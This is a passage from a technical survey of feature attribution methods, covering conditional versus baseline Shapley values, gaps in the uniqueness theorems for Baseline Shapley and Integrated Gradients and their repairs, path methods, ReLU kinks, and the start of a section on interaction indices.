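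Correlation is only part of the reason. Sundararajan and Najmi estimated each conditional expectation by averaging over the patients who exactly matched the input on the features in S. If no other patient shares any of the input's values, fixing any single feature leaves only the patient being explained. The first feature in each order then gets all the credit, so each of the ten features ends up with a tenth of the total. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data is enough to give body mass index and sex identical scores in this way. Counting near matches as matches reduced the problem, but the scores changed with the tolerance, and there was no clear way to choose it. A better estimate of the conditional distribution would remove this source of error, but not the credit that comes from real correlation.

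An unused feature also affects the other features' scores. If y² is explained as a function of y alone, y gets 22.5, but adding x to the list of features halves that to 11.25. Sundararajan and Najmi present a similar comparison as a failure of linearity. They score y² as a model of y alone and x as a model of x alone, so y gets 22.5 from the first model and 0 from the second. In the sum y² + x, with both features listed, y gets 13.25. But if both features are also listed for the separate models, y gets 11.25 from y² and 2 from x, which add up to 13.25. Conditional Shapley values are linear for a fixed list of features, and changing the list alters the scores.

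*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* reaches the same conclusion about duplicates. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with an average of zero. At an input where both are 1, each gets a conditional score of ½. Adding a feature C that always equals B changes the scores to ⅔ for A and ⅙ each for B and C, so B and C together get ⅓, less than the ½ that B got alone. If B is a sensitive attribute and C an innocent-looking copy, the result of a fairness audit depends on whether the auditor counts C as a separate feature.

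### The uniqueness theorem for Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi avoid the confusion between f and v by stating their axioms directly for f. They prove that, under some "minor technical conditions", Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies five axioms for every model, input and baseline: linearity, dummy, symmetry, affine scale invariance (scores stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change) and demand monotonicity. Only demand monotonicity is new here. It requires that if the model's output never falls as feature i rises, then raising feature i in the input must not lower that feature's score.

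Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity because the input value of feature i affects only the first term of each difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). Integrated Gradients violates it. For f = min(x1, x2) with a baseline of (0, 0), it gives x1 a score of 0.9 at the input (0.9, 1) but 0 at (5, 1).

At (5, 1), Baseline Shapley gives ½ to each feature, since the minimum is 0 whenever either feature is at its baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi mistakenly print 2.5 and −1.5. Those numbers would follow if v(x1) were 5 and v(x2) were 1, as if an absent feature were dropped from the minimum instead of being set to its baseline.

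The proof borrows a result from economics about dividing a shared cost among users according to their demands. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, showed that among additive methods that satisfy dummy, only the random-order values satisfy both scale invariance and demand monotonicity. These values average each user's added cost over orders of arrival, and adding symmetry makes all orders equally likely. In cost-sharing problems the baseline is zero and the cost never falls when a demand rises, but a model's output can fall when a feature's value rises. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore write the model as the difference between two functions that never fall, and treat the scores for each as cost shares.

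The theorem as printed has two gaps. The first is that its list of axioms omits completeness, which is an axiom of the cost-sharing theorem it relies on. Doubling every Baseline Shapley score gives a different method that still satisfies all five listed axioms, so completeness must be added unless it is one of the unnamed technical conditions.

The second gap is in the proof. Cost shares can't be negative, but linearity and affine scale invariance do not guarantee non-negative scores for a non-decreasing function. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) give a one-feature counterexample, the method that scores the feature f(x′) − f(x). It satisfies both axioms, but for f(x) = x, with baseline x′ = 0 and input x = 1, the score is −1. They criticize Sundararajan and Najmi's uniqueness claim for Integrated Gradients, but the proof for Baseline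 Shapley uses the same step and so has the same gap.

The counterexample does not refute the Baseline Shapley theorem, because the method in it violates completeness and demand monotonicity. Lundstrom and colleagues repair the step by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that if the model never decreases on the way from the baseline to the input, no feature may get a negative score. Baseline Shapley satisfies this axiom because every difference it averages is non-negative in that case. Adding both completeness and non-decreasing positivity to the list of axioms makes the argument valid.

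It would also be enough to add the milder condition that a feature always gets a score of zero when its input value equals its baseline value. Demand monotonicity then prevents the score from falling below zero as the feature's value rises, which is what the proof needs. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, had already included a condition of this kind, a nonnegativity axiom, in a uniqueness theorem for a narrower set of models.

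Even after the repair, the theorem covers only methods that compare the input with a single baseline. Conditional Shapley values depend on a data distribution instead, so the theorem does not rule them out in favour of Baseline Shapley. The theorem also does not specify which baseline to use. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally.

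Sundararajan and Najmi see some advantage in the freedom to choose a baseline. A rejected loan applicant cannot change their age, so a lender could choose a baseline with the applicant's age. Age then gets a score of zero, which leaves the attribution to features the applicant can change. Where no single baseline stands out, they suggest the random version, which averages the scores over a distribution of baselines. Averaging preserves linearity, dummy and demand monotonicity, but it preserves symmetry only if the distribution treats the symmetric features alike.

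### Correlated data and unrealistic inputs

A small example illustrates much of the dispute between the conditional and baseline versions. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. One model outputs x1 and another outputs x2, so they agree on every input that occurs. At (1, 1), the conditional version gives each feature ¼ in both models. The random baseline gives (½, 0) for the first model and (0, ½) for the second. Its results differ because it uses the models' outputs at (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data.

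Janzing and colleagues defend the random baseline on causal grounds. Whatever causes what in the outside world, the numbers fed into a model cause its output. To measure the effect of some inputs, we should set them by hand and leave the others to vary as they normally do. In the notation of causal inference,

E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S; X_{N∖S})],

where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes. The right-hand side is the random-baseline value function. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional expectations and used the random baseline only as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was the right definition all along, so that attempts to estimate the conditional expectation more accurately make SHAP worse.

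The main objection to this method is that it relies on the model's output for inputs unlike its training data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* gives the example of a dataset in which the third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature alone almost always produces a combination that can't exist. The model is extrapolating there, but its output still affects the scores. Sarpong and Commey report a similar objection from Aas, Jullum and Løland, that evaluating the model at such points can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated features.

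Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) add in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model can match the true function on all realistic data and still have very different Shapley values from it. A lender could exploit this in the two-feature case, where x1 is a protected characteristic, by building a model that follows x1 for every real applicant but x2 at the two impossible inputs. That model equals x2 at every input, so the random baseline gives the protected characteristic zero. Taufiq and colleagues describe larger-scale uses of this kind of trick by Slack and colleagues, whose models relied only on sensitive features for realistic inputs but had Shapley values that gave those features no credit.

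Credit for unused features can be useful. A lender's model may not take race as an input but may rely on a close substitute for it. The conditional version can reveal this if the auditor includes race among the features, while the random baseline will always give race a score of zero. But a non-zero score from the conditional version doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

The two-feature case shows that no method can avoid both problems and keep completeness. If a method uses only the model's outputs on realistic inputs, it must give the features the same scores in the models x1 and x2, because the models agree on all of those inputs. Dummy requires x2 to get zero in the first model and x1 to get zero in the second, so both features must get zero in both models. But completeness requires the scores to sum to ½. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance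 measures* calls the choice a "catch-22", and in this case the conflict is logical, so no value function can remove it.

The proposed compromises therefore have to give something up. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes multiplying the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unrealistic inputs count for little. Taufiq and colleagues object that this method explains the product rather than the model. With two independent standard normal features and f = exp(x1²/2), the density cancels the x1 term and the product depends only on x2, so x1 gets zero attribution although it is the only feature the model uses.

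Taufiq and colleagues' own method, ManifoldShap, sets the present features by hand, as the random baseline does, but keeps only the resulting inputs that fall inside a realistic region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X ∈ Z].

This protects the scores from manipulation outside Z, and Taufiq and colleagues find it less sensitive to correlations than the conditional version. But it doesn't remove the conflict. If Z contains only (0, 0) and (1, 1), setting x2 to 1 leaves (1, 1) as the only allowed input, and the unused feature gets ¼ again.

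The baseline versions seem better for finding out how a model responds when someone changes one of its inputs, provided the model could plausibly receive the changed inputs, while the conditional version is better for finding out what a person's characteristics reveal about the model's output. Researchers have not settled on either as the default. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, adopt the random-baseline value function before stating any axioms. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the conditional version standard and does not pursue the alternative.

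### Does the value function matter more than the axioms?

Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025), in *Beyond Shapley Values*, argue that the usual axioms address the wrong step in constructing an attribution. The steps are to choose a quantity to explain, a value function for it, and a rule that condenses the 2ⁿ values into n scores. Shapley's axioms govern only the last step, aggregation. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that the axioms do little to justify using Shapley values to explain models, and that the choice of value function matters most. They keep only the completeness axiom.

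Their example is f = x1 + x2 + x1·x2, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. With conditional expectations, the Shapley value of x1 is

x1 + x1·x2/2 + (ρ/2)(x1 + x1² − x2 − x2² − 1).

The first two terms come from the model's formula, and the last comes from the correlation in the data. At the input (1, 2) with ρ = ½, the scores are 0.75 and 3.75. Il Idrissi and colleagues prefer a value function that replaces conditional expectations with what they call oblique projections, which account for the dependence between features. This removes the last term, and the scores become 2 and 3. Baseline Shapley with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same scores in this example.

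The two-feature case supports their claim that no aggregation rule can correct a poor value function. Under conditional expectations, the models x1 and x2 have the same value function, which is ½ for the empty set and 1 for every other subset. Any rule that uses only those four numbers gives both models the same scores, whichever axioms it satisfies.

It is harder to show that the value function always matters most, because the aggregation rule makes the larger difference in the running example. The four value functions in the first table give x1 scores between 2 and 5. With the baseline fixed at (0, 0), the two fixed-order rules, which also satisfy completeness, give x1 scores of 2 and 8. Also, not all axioms are limited to aggregation. The Baseline Shapley theorem states its axioms for the model itself, so within the class of single-baseline methods it determines both the value function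 and the aggregation rule.

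## Integrated Gradients: a uniqueness claim that failed and was repaired

Baseline Shapley evaluates a model only where each feature has either its baseline value or its input value. Path methods also use the points in between. They move the features gradually from the baseline to the input and credit each feature with the change in output that its own movement produces.

### Path methods and completeness

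Let γ(t) be a continuous, piecewise smooth path from the baseline, γ(0) = x′, to the input, γ(1) = x. Its coordinate γᵢ(t) is the value of feature i at time t. The path method for γ gives feature i the score

Aᵢ(x, x′, f) = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) dt.

At each moment the formula multiplies the model's slope in feature i by the speed at which the feature moves, and the integral adds up these products. Integrated Gradients uses the straight line γ(t) = x′ + t(x − x′). Each feature then moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so

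IGᵢ(x, x′, f) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the same rule in 1974, and economists use it to divide shared costs.

For a smooth model, every path method satisfies completeness. By the chain rule, the products for all the features add up to the rate at which the output changes along the path:

Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) · γᵢ′(t) = d/dt f(γ(t)).

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives Σᵢ Aᵢ = f(x) − f(x′), which is the fundamental theorem for line integrals. The other axioms are easier to prove. Linearity holds because the slope of a weighted sum of models is the weighted sum of their slopes. Dummy holds because a feature that never affects the output has a slope of zero everywhere. Implementation invariance holds because two networks that compute the same function have the same slopes.

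The choice of path matters only where features interact. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) illustrates this with x1·x2 at the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). If we draw the path in a unit square with x1 on the horizontal axis, x1's score is the area under the path and x2's score is the area above it. For the running example, f = 2·x1 + 6·x1·x2, a path with area a under it therefore gives x1 a score of 2 + 6a and x2 a score of 6(1 − a). The straight line has a = ½, so the scores are 5 and 3. Moving x1 first and then x2 follows the bottom and right edges of the square, so a = 0 and the scores are 2 and 6.

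### The two steps of the 2017 claim

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line in two steps:

1. Path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness.
2. Integrated Gradients is the only path method that satisfies symmetry.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" does not prove the first step, but cites a theorem about cost sharing and remarks that the two problems are the same when the baseline is fixed at zero. It gives a short proof of the second step in an appendix. Both steps are false as stated.

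Sundararajan, who co-wrote the Integrated Gradients paper, had made a more careful claim six years earlier. He and Sun noted that attribution, unlike cost sharing, allows functions that decrease as a variable increases, and that negative scores can then make sense. They wrote only that they suspected the uniqueness results would carry over "after some appropriate modification".

### Why the first step fails

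The first step uses a theorem from Friedman's *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (2004), which represents additive cost-sharing methods as sums of path methods. An earlier working paper by Friedman describes these sums as weighted averages of possibly infinitely many path methods, and requires the dummy axiom.

Every path in Friedman's theorem is monotone, meaning that no feature reverses direction along it. Lundstrom and colleagues traced the failure of the first step to the same mismatch as in the Baseline Shapley proof. In cost sharing, costs never fall when a demand rises and cost shares are never negative, but a network's output can fall as a feature rises. Completeness then makes some negative scores unavoidable, and once attribution methods allow them, the axioms no longer exclude non-monotone paths.

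Lundstrom and colleagues' counterexample uses f = x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path goes from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then to (1, 1), and finally to (1, 0). On the first leg x1 is 0, so moving x2 has no effect. On the second leg x2 is 1, so raising x1 adds 1 to the output. On the third leg x1 is 1, so lowering x2 subtracts 1. The scores are 1 for x1 and −1 for x2, which sum to zero, as completeness requires.

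This method satisfies all four axioms in the first step, as every path method does. But a monotone path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) must keep x2 at 0 throughout, which gives both features an attribution of zero, so no average of monotone paths can produce attributions of 1 and −1.

Paths that double back also undermine another argument in the original paper. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a feature to get a non-zero score if it is the only one that differs between input and baseline and the output changes. They derived this property from completeness, but Lundstrom and colleagues point out that the derivation works for monotone paths and not in general. For the model x1 − x1·x2, the same three-leg path gives x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of 1, although only x1 differs between input and baseline.

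Adding loops to the path can make the scores arbitrarily extreme. Suppose the path first makes one lap of the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) and back to (0, 0), then takes the straight line to (1, 1). In the running example, the lap adds −6 to x1's score and +6 to x2's, so the final scores are −1 and 9 instead of 5 and 3. A second lap makes them −7 and 15. Each pair still sums to 8. Lundstrom and colleagues used the one-lap path to refute a similar 2020 claim by Xu and colleagues, whose list of axioms also included affine scale invariance.

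Lundstrom and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that a weaker form of the first step holds, with averages over all paths, monotone or not. They limit the length of the paths because an average over paths that loop more and more times may not converge. They do prove that under linearity and dummy, feature i's score depends only on the input, the baseline and the model's slope in that feature. If two models have the same slope in xᵢ everywhere, their difference does not vary with xᵢ, so dummy gives feature i a score of zero for the difference. Linearity then makes its scores in the two models equal.

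### Non-decreasing positivity

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step with non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that also repairs the Baseline Shapley proof. It forbids negative scores when the model is non-decreasing from x′ to x, meaning its output never falls along any monotone path between the two points. The running example is non-decreasing from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the axiom rules out the score of −1 from the one-lap path.

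For smooth models, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods:

A(x, x′, f) = ∫ A^γ(x, x′, f) dμ(γ).

Here A^γ is the path method for γ, and μ is a probability distribution over the monotone paths from x′ to x. The distribution may depend on the input and the baseline, but it must be the same for every model.

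One direction of the proof is short. Suppose f is non-decreasing along every monotone path from the baseline to the input. If feature i increases along such a path, the slope of f with respect to i is never negative. If it decreases, the slope is never positive. Either way, the slope times the feature's rate of change is never negative, so the feature's score, which is the integral of that product along the path, is never negative.

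The other direction reduces attribution to cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues first show that only the model's behaviour in the box between baseline and input matters. They then shift and flip the axes so that the baseline is zero and every feature increases from baseline to input. The model may still decrease in places, but its slopes are bounded, so adding a steep enough linear function makes it non-decreasing. For example, x1 − x1·x2 falls as x2 rises, but adding x2 gives x1 + x2 − x1·x2, whose slopes, 1 − x2 and 1 − x1, are never negative on the unit square. Non-decreasing positivity makes the scores for the new function valid cost shares, so Friedman's theorem applies. Linearity then lets us subtract the scores for the added function to recover those for the original model.

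The repaired theorem permits many methods, including Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value. In the running example, x1 can have any score from 2 to 8, because the area under a monotone path can be anything from 0 to 1.

### Why the second step fails

The original proof of the second step uses an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros. Suppose xᵢ exceeds xⱼ on a stretch of a monotone path, between a point where both equal a and a point where both equal b. The proof constructs a symmetric model for which this path gives the two features different scores.

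The product xᵢ·xⱼ does not always give the two features different scores when the path leaves the diagonal. A path could run below the diagonal and then above it, with equal areas on the two sides, and the scores would match. The proof therefore needs a model that varies only during one stretch where the path stays on one side. Lerma and Lucas noticed that the original proof defines its function inconsistently. Where one feature is at most a and the other is at least b, one line of the definition gives 0 and another gives (b − a)².

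Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use a cleaner function, the product xᵢ·xⱼ clipped to stay between a² and b², which a network can compute with two ReLUs. (A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise.) During the stretch, the slope in xᵢ is xⱼ, the smaller value, and the slope in xⱼ is xᵢ, the larger. Both features go from a to b, so the larger slope gives xⱼ the higher score and symmetry fails.

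This argument shows that two features must move together if they start at the same value and end at the same value. It doesn't show that the whole path is straight, because symmetry doesn't constrain features whose values differ in the input or in the baseline.

Lerma and Lucas exploit this gap with a path that is curved exactly when the two features differ at one end or the other. Let D = (x′1 − x′2)² + (x1 − x2)². Their path is

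γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + t(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + t(t − 1)·D·sgn(xᵢ − x′ᵢ),

where sgn is 1 for a feature that rises, −1 for one that falls and 0 for one that stays put. If the features have equal baseline values and equal input values, D is zero and the path is straight, so the method satisfies symmetry.

Now take f = x1·x2 at the input (2, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Here D = 1, and the path becomes x1 = t + t², x2 = t². The scores are

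A₁ = ∫₀¹ t²·(1 + 2t) dt = 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6,

A₂ = ∫₀¹ (t + t²)·2t dt = 2/3 + 1/2 = 7/6.

These attributions sum to 2, the value of the product at (2, 1), but they differ from the Integrated Gradients attributions, which are 1 and 1. A second path method therefore satisfies symmetry, so the uniqueness claim is false.

Lerma and Lucas included the sgn term to make their paths monotone, but it does so only if D is no larger than the distance that each moving feature travels. At the input (3, 1), D is 4 and x1 = 4t² − t, which dips below zero before it rises. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give another counterexample, for features between 0 and 1, that is always monotone:

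γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²).

For x1·x2 at (1, ½) with baseline (0, 0), it gives scores of 0.4 and 0.1, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger symmetry axiom that also covers features with unequal values, but it still permits paths other than the straight line. Under this axiom, if the model is symmetric in two features and we swap their values in both the input and the baseline, their scores must swap too. This only requires the method to treat mirror-image cases alike. A method can go from (1, 0) to (2, 1) through (2, 0), provided that it also goes from (0, 1) to (1, 2) through (0, 2), and it can follow the straight line between all other pairs of points.

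Lerma and Lucas object to the theorem, which was supposed to give a reason for choosing the straight line beyond its simplicity. They call their own curved path an artificial modification of that line and see no reason to use it without some justification.

### Affine scale invariance

The missing condition is affine scale invariance, which is also an axiom of the Baseline Shapley theorem. To state it formally, let T replace xᵢ with c·xᵢ + d, where c is not zero. The axiom requires

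A(x, x′, f) = A(T(x), T(x′), f∘T⁻¹),

where f∘T⁻¹ is the model that converts the feature back to its old units before using it. For example, if a model takes a temperature in Fahrenheit and we add a step that lets it accept Celsius, the scores should stay the same.

The curved path violates this axiom. If x1 in the example above is measured in units twice as large, its value falls from 2 to 1 and the model becomes 2·x1·x2. The outputs stay the same, but the features now have equal values and the path is straight. The scores change from 5/6 and 7/6 to 1 and 1, even though only the units changed.

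Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that Integrated Gradients is the only method based on a single monotone path that satisfies symmetry and affine scale invariance. If every feature differs from its baseline, we can rescale the features so that the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones. Symmetry then makes all the features move together, so the path is the diagonal. Undoing the rescaling turns the diagonal into the straight line from x′ to x. A feature that equals its baseline cannot move along a monotone path, so it gets zero attribution, as it does under Integrated Gradients.

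The restriction to a single path is necessary because the Shapley value also satisfies both axioms, as does any fixed mixture of the two methods. For 2·x1 + 6·x1²·x2 at (1, 1), where the two methods disagree, an equal mixture attributes 5.5 to x1 and 2.5 to x2.

The main argument for using a single path is that it takes less computation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a 100-by-100 image has 10,000 pixels, so switching the pixels on in just one order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network. Integrated Gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient calculations. This is a good reason to prefer it in practice, but it is unrelated to whether the scores are faithful.

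### Four characterisations

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove four uniqueness theorems for Integrated Gradients in their 2025 paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. The first is the one above, and the other three do not assume a path in advance. The table lists the conditions for each.

| Condition | Single path | Proportionality | Symmetric monotonicity | Monomials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
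| Linearity | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Completeness | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Dummy | yes | – | yes | – |
| Non-decreasing positivity | yes | yes | for ReLU networks | – |
| Single path | yes | – | – | – |
| Symmetry | yes | – | – | – |
| Affine scale invariance | yes | yes | – | – |
| Proportionality | – | yes | – | – |
| Symmetric monotonicity | – | – | yes | – |
| Fixed scores for monomials | – | – | – | yes |
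| Continuity for Taylor approximations | – | – | – | yes |
| Models covered | smooth and ReLU | smooth and ReLU | smooth and ReLU | smooth only |

In the first column, every monotone path method satisfies the first four conditions. "Smooth" here means analytic, so the function equals a power series near each point.

#### Proportionality

*Proportionality* requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the model depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero. For (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1), completeness requires the scores to sum to 27, so proportionality makes them 18 and 9. The Shapley value gives 17 and 10.

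The axiom comes from cost sharing, where Friedman and Moulin call it average cost pricing for homogeneous goods. If all users want the same good, they should pay the same price per unit. They showed that Aumann–Shapley pricing is the only additive method that satisfies this condition, scale invariance and dummy.

A small calculation shows how a condition on such special models can determine the scores for others. Affine scale invariance extends proportionality from sums to weighted sums. At (1, 1), for example, (x1 + 2·x2)² equals 9, and the weighted values are 1 and 2, so the scores must be 3 and 6. We can also write

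x1·x2 = (5/2)(x1 + x2)² − ½(x1 + 2·x2)² − ½(2·x1 + x2)².

The scores for x1 in the three squares are 2, 3 and 6. By linearity, its score in the product is therefore 5 − 1.5 − 3 = 0.5. The same method works for any polynomial.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that proportionality looks more sensible for cost sharing than for machine learning. It suits a credit model that uses only an applicant's total debt, since each loan would get a share proportional to its size, but it is harder to defend when a model adds unlike quantities. Sun and Sundararajan report that even Friedman and Moulin found the axiom rather unnatural, because it applies only to some problems.

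#### Symmetric monotonicity

*Symmetric monotonicity* compares the scores of different features, possibly in different models. Suppose that the slope of f in xᵢ is never greater than the slope of g in xⱼ, anywhere in the box between baseline and input. Then feature i's score per unit of change must be no greater than feature j's:

Aᵢ(x, x′, f)/(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ≤ Aⱼ(x, x′, g)/(xⱼ − x′ⱼ).

A feature whose input value equals its baseline value must get zero attribution. The condition resembles the strong monotonicity in Young's theorem for the Shapley value, but uses slopes instead of the amounts a feature adds to subsets. Young also used the symmetric version in 1985 to characterise Aumann–Shapley cost sharing.

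If the slopes are equal, the inequality holds in both directions, so the scores per unit must be equal too. This determines the scores for x1·x2 at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). Its slope in x1 is x2, which is also the slope of ½·x2² in x2. Dummy and completeness give x2 a score of ½ in ½·x2², so x1 must get ½ in x1·x2. Repeating the step gives the scores for products with higher powers, and linearity extends them to all polynomials. For other smooth models, the proof uses polynomials whose slopes are just above and just below the model's slope, so the score lies between two values that converge.

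The Shapley value violates this axiom. The slope of x1·x2² in x1 equals the slope of x2³/3 in x2, but at (1, 1) the Shapley value gives x1 a score of ½ for the first function and x2 a score of ⅓ for the second.

To cover ReLU networks, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn either add non-decreasing positivity or restate the condition in terms of small changes in the features instead of slopes. The axiom seems easiest to accept for features with a common unit, such as pixels. Comparing the effect of one more year of credit history with that of one more dollar of income is little help in deciding which feature should get the larger attribution.

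#### Monomials

The fourth theorem starts from the scores for monomials, which are products of powers, such as x1^100·x2. At (2, 2) with a baseline of zero, the example equals 2^101. The Shapley value gives each feature half of this, 2^100, because setting either feature to zero makes the product zero.

For Integrated Gradients, both features equal 2t along the path. The slope in x1 is 100·(2t)^99·(2t) = 100·(2t)^100, so

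IG₁ = 2 ∫₀¹ 100·(2t)^100 dt = (100/101)·2^101.

The remaining 2^101/101 goes to x2, so the split is 100 to 1. In general, Integrated Gradients divides a monomial in proportion to the exponents. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the equal split naive because the output is calculated by multiplying by x1 a hundred times and by x2 only once.

That argument depends on how the model's designer encodes the features. If the model receives u = x1^100 instead of x1, the function becomes u·x2 and Integrated Gradients splits the same output equally. Affine scale invariance does not prevent this, because it covers only changes of unit and zero point. The same problem can arise when one version of a model takes income as its input and another takes the logarithm of income. The Shapley value is the same for both versions if the baseline is also the same, because it uses only the outputs with each feature at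 its actual or baseline value.

Sun and Sundararajan showed that the two methods agree for every input and baseline exactly when the function is a sum in which each term is either a function of a single feature or a product in which no feature has a power above one. The running example has this form, so the two methods agree on it.

To extend the scores from monomials to other models, the theorem uses Taylor approximations, which are polynomials that match the model more and more closely near the baseline. Linearity determines the scores for these polynomials, and the continuity condition requires those scores to approach the model's scores. The theorem's formal statement omits linearity, although Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's summary table includes it. Without linearity, a method could give single monomials the right scores and everything else zero.

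The theorem must also be restricted from all analytic functions to those whose Taylor series converges throughout the box between baseline and input. Polynomials meet this condition, but many networks built from sigmoids do not. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), is analytic, but its Taylor series at zero converges only for x between −π and π. At x = 4 the Taylor approximations grow without limit, and by completeness so do their scores. Integrated Gradients therefore violates the continuity condition for this function.

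### Kinks and ties

Networks with ReLU or max operations have kinks, where the slope changes abruptly and has no single value. Sundararajan and colleagues claimed completeness for any function that is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point out that these conditions don't guarantee it. Cantor's staircase is a continuous function that climbs from 0 to 1 although its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of the 1 that completeness requires.

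They prove completeness under two stronger conditions. The first is that the function is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how steep it can be. This excludes the staircase but includes the usual ReLU networks. The second is that the slopes exist at almost every point of the path itself. A path that crosses a kink and moves on satisfies this, since one missing point does not affect an integral.

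The second condition fails for max(x1, x2) at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The two features are equal at every point on the straight line from baseline to input, so the whole path lies on the function's kink, where its partial derivatives do not exist, and Integrated Gradients is undefined. In practice, a max-pooling layer that compares pixels directly produces such a tie whenever the baseline is black and the two brightest pixels in a group are equally bright.

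Inputs close to a tie are also a problem. At (1, 0.99), x1 is the larger feature along the whole path, so it gets a score of 1 and x2 gets 0. At (0.99, 1) the scores are reversed. The Shapley values change much less, from 0.505 and 0.495 to 0.495 and 0.505. Lundstrom and colleagues prove more generally that Integrated Gradients can be hypersensitive to the input in networks with ReLU or max operations. They also bound the sensitivity for models whose slopes change gradually. If the slope in feature i never exceeds M in size, the slopes are Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and feature i ranges from aᵢ to bᵢ, then that feature's score changes by at most M + L·|aᵢ − bᵢ|/2 per unit of change in the input.

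Software usually returns scores at a tie because it assigns a slope to the kink by convention. If that convention sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, writing the maximum as ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2 gives scores of 0 and 1 at (1, 1), while writing it as ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 gives 1 and 0. The two formulas compute the same function, so the convention violates implementation invariance.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn handle kinks by replacing each ReLU with the smooth softplus function ln(1 + e^(αz))/α, which gets closer to ReLU as α grows. They prove that the smoothed network's scores converge to the original's if almost none of the path lies at points where the network is badly behaved. The tie at (1, 1) does not meet this condition, but the smoothed scores still have a limit there. Softplus has a slope of ½ at zero for every α, so both ways of writing the maximum give each feature ½. Only this answer satisfies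 symmetry and completeness, but the characterisations do not establish it because they cover only cases in which Integrated Gradients already has a value.

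## Interactions between features: several unique answers

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients must divide the joint term 6·x1·x2 between x1 and x2, because they only score single features. An interaction index can give the joint effect its own score. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, show why this is useful by comparing two networks on the review "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, while a simpler convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT the pair "not bad" had a positive interaction, even though "bad" is a negative word. The convolutional network had mostly learned negative pairs such as "movie not".

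Interaction indices also have uniqueness theorems, but different theorems single out different indices, which give different scores for the same model. In *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli, Kolpaczki and colleagues (2023) count three rival extensions of the Shapley value and call the choice of a unique one an open question.

### Measuring a joint effect

The discrete derivative measures what a group of features adds together. For one feature it is the usual marginal contribution, Δᵢv(T) = v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T). For a pair, it is the change in one feature's marginal contribution when the other joins:

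Δᵢⱼv(T) = v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T).

For any group S outside T,

Δ_S v(T) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(T ∪ L).

When T is empty, this is the Möbius coefficient of S, which is 6 for the pair in the running example.

With more than two features, the interaction between a pair can depend on T, the set of other features present. In the unanimity game u₁₂₃, for example, three features are worth 1 only when all are present. x1 and x2 add nothing when x3 is absent, so Δ₁₂v(∅) = 0, but they jointly add 1 when x3 is present, so Δ₁₂v({x3}) = 1. A single score for the pair has to combine these two numbers.

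An interaction index of order k scores every group of up to k features, including single features. The Shapley axioms apply to these indices with small changes, except linearity, which stays the same. Dummy gives zero to any group that contains a dummy feature. Symmetry gives equal scores to groups that differ only by interchangeable features. Completeness requires the scores of all the groups to add up to the total being explained. Fumagalli and colleagues note that linearity, symmetry and dummy alone make the score of any group S a weighted sum of its discrete derivatives at sets T of other features, with weights that depend only on the sizes of S and T.

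### Why the Shapley axioms no longer suffice

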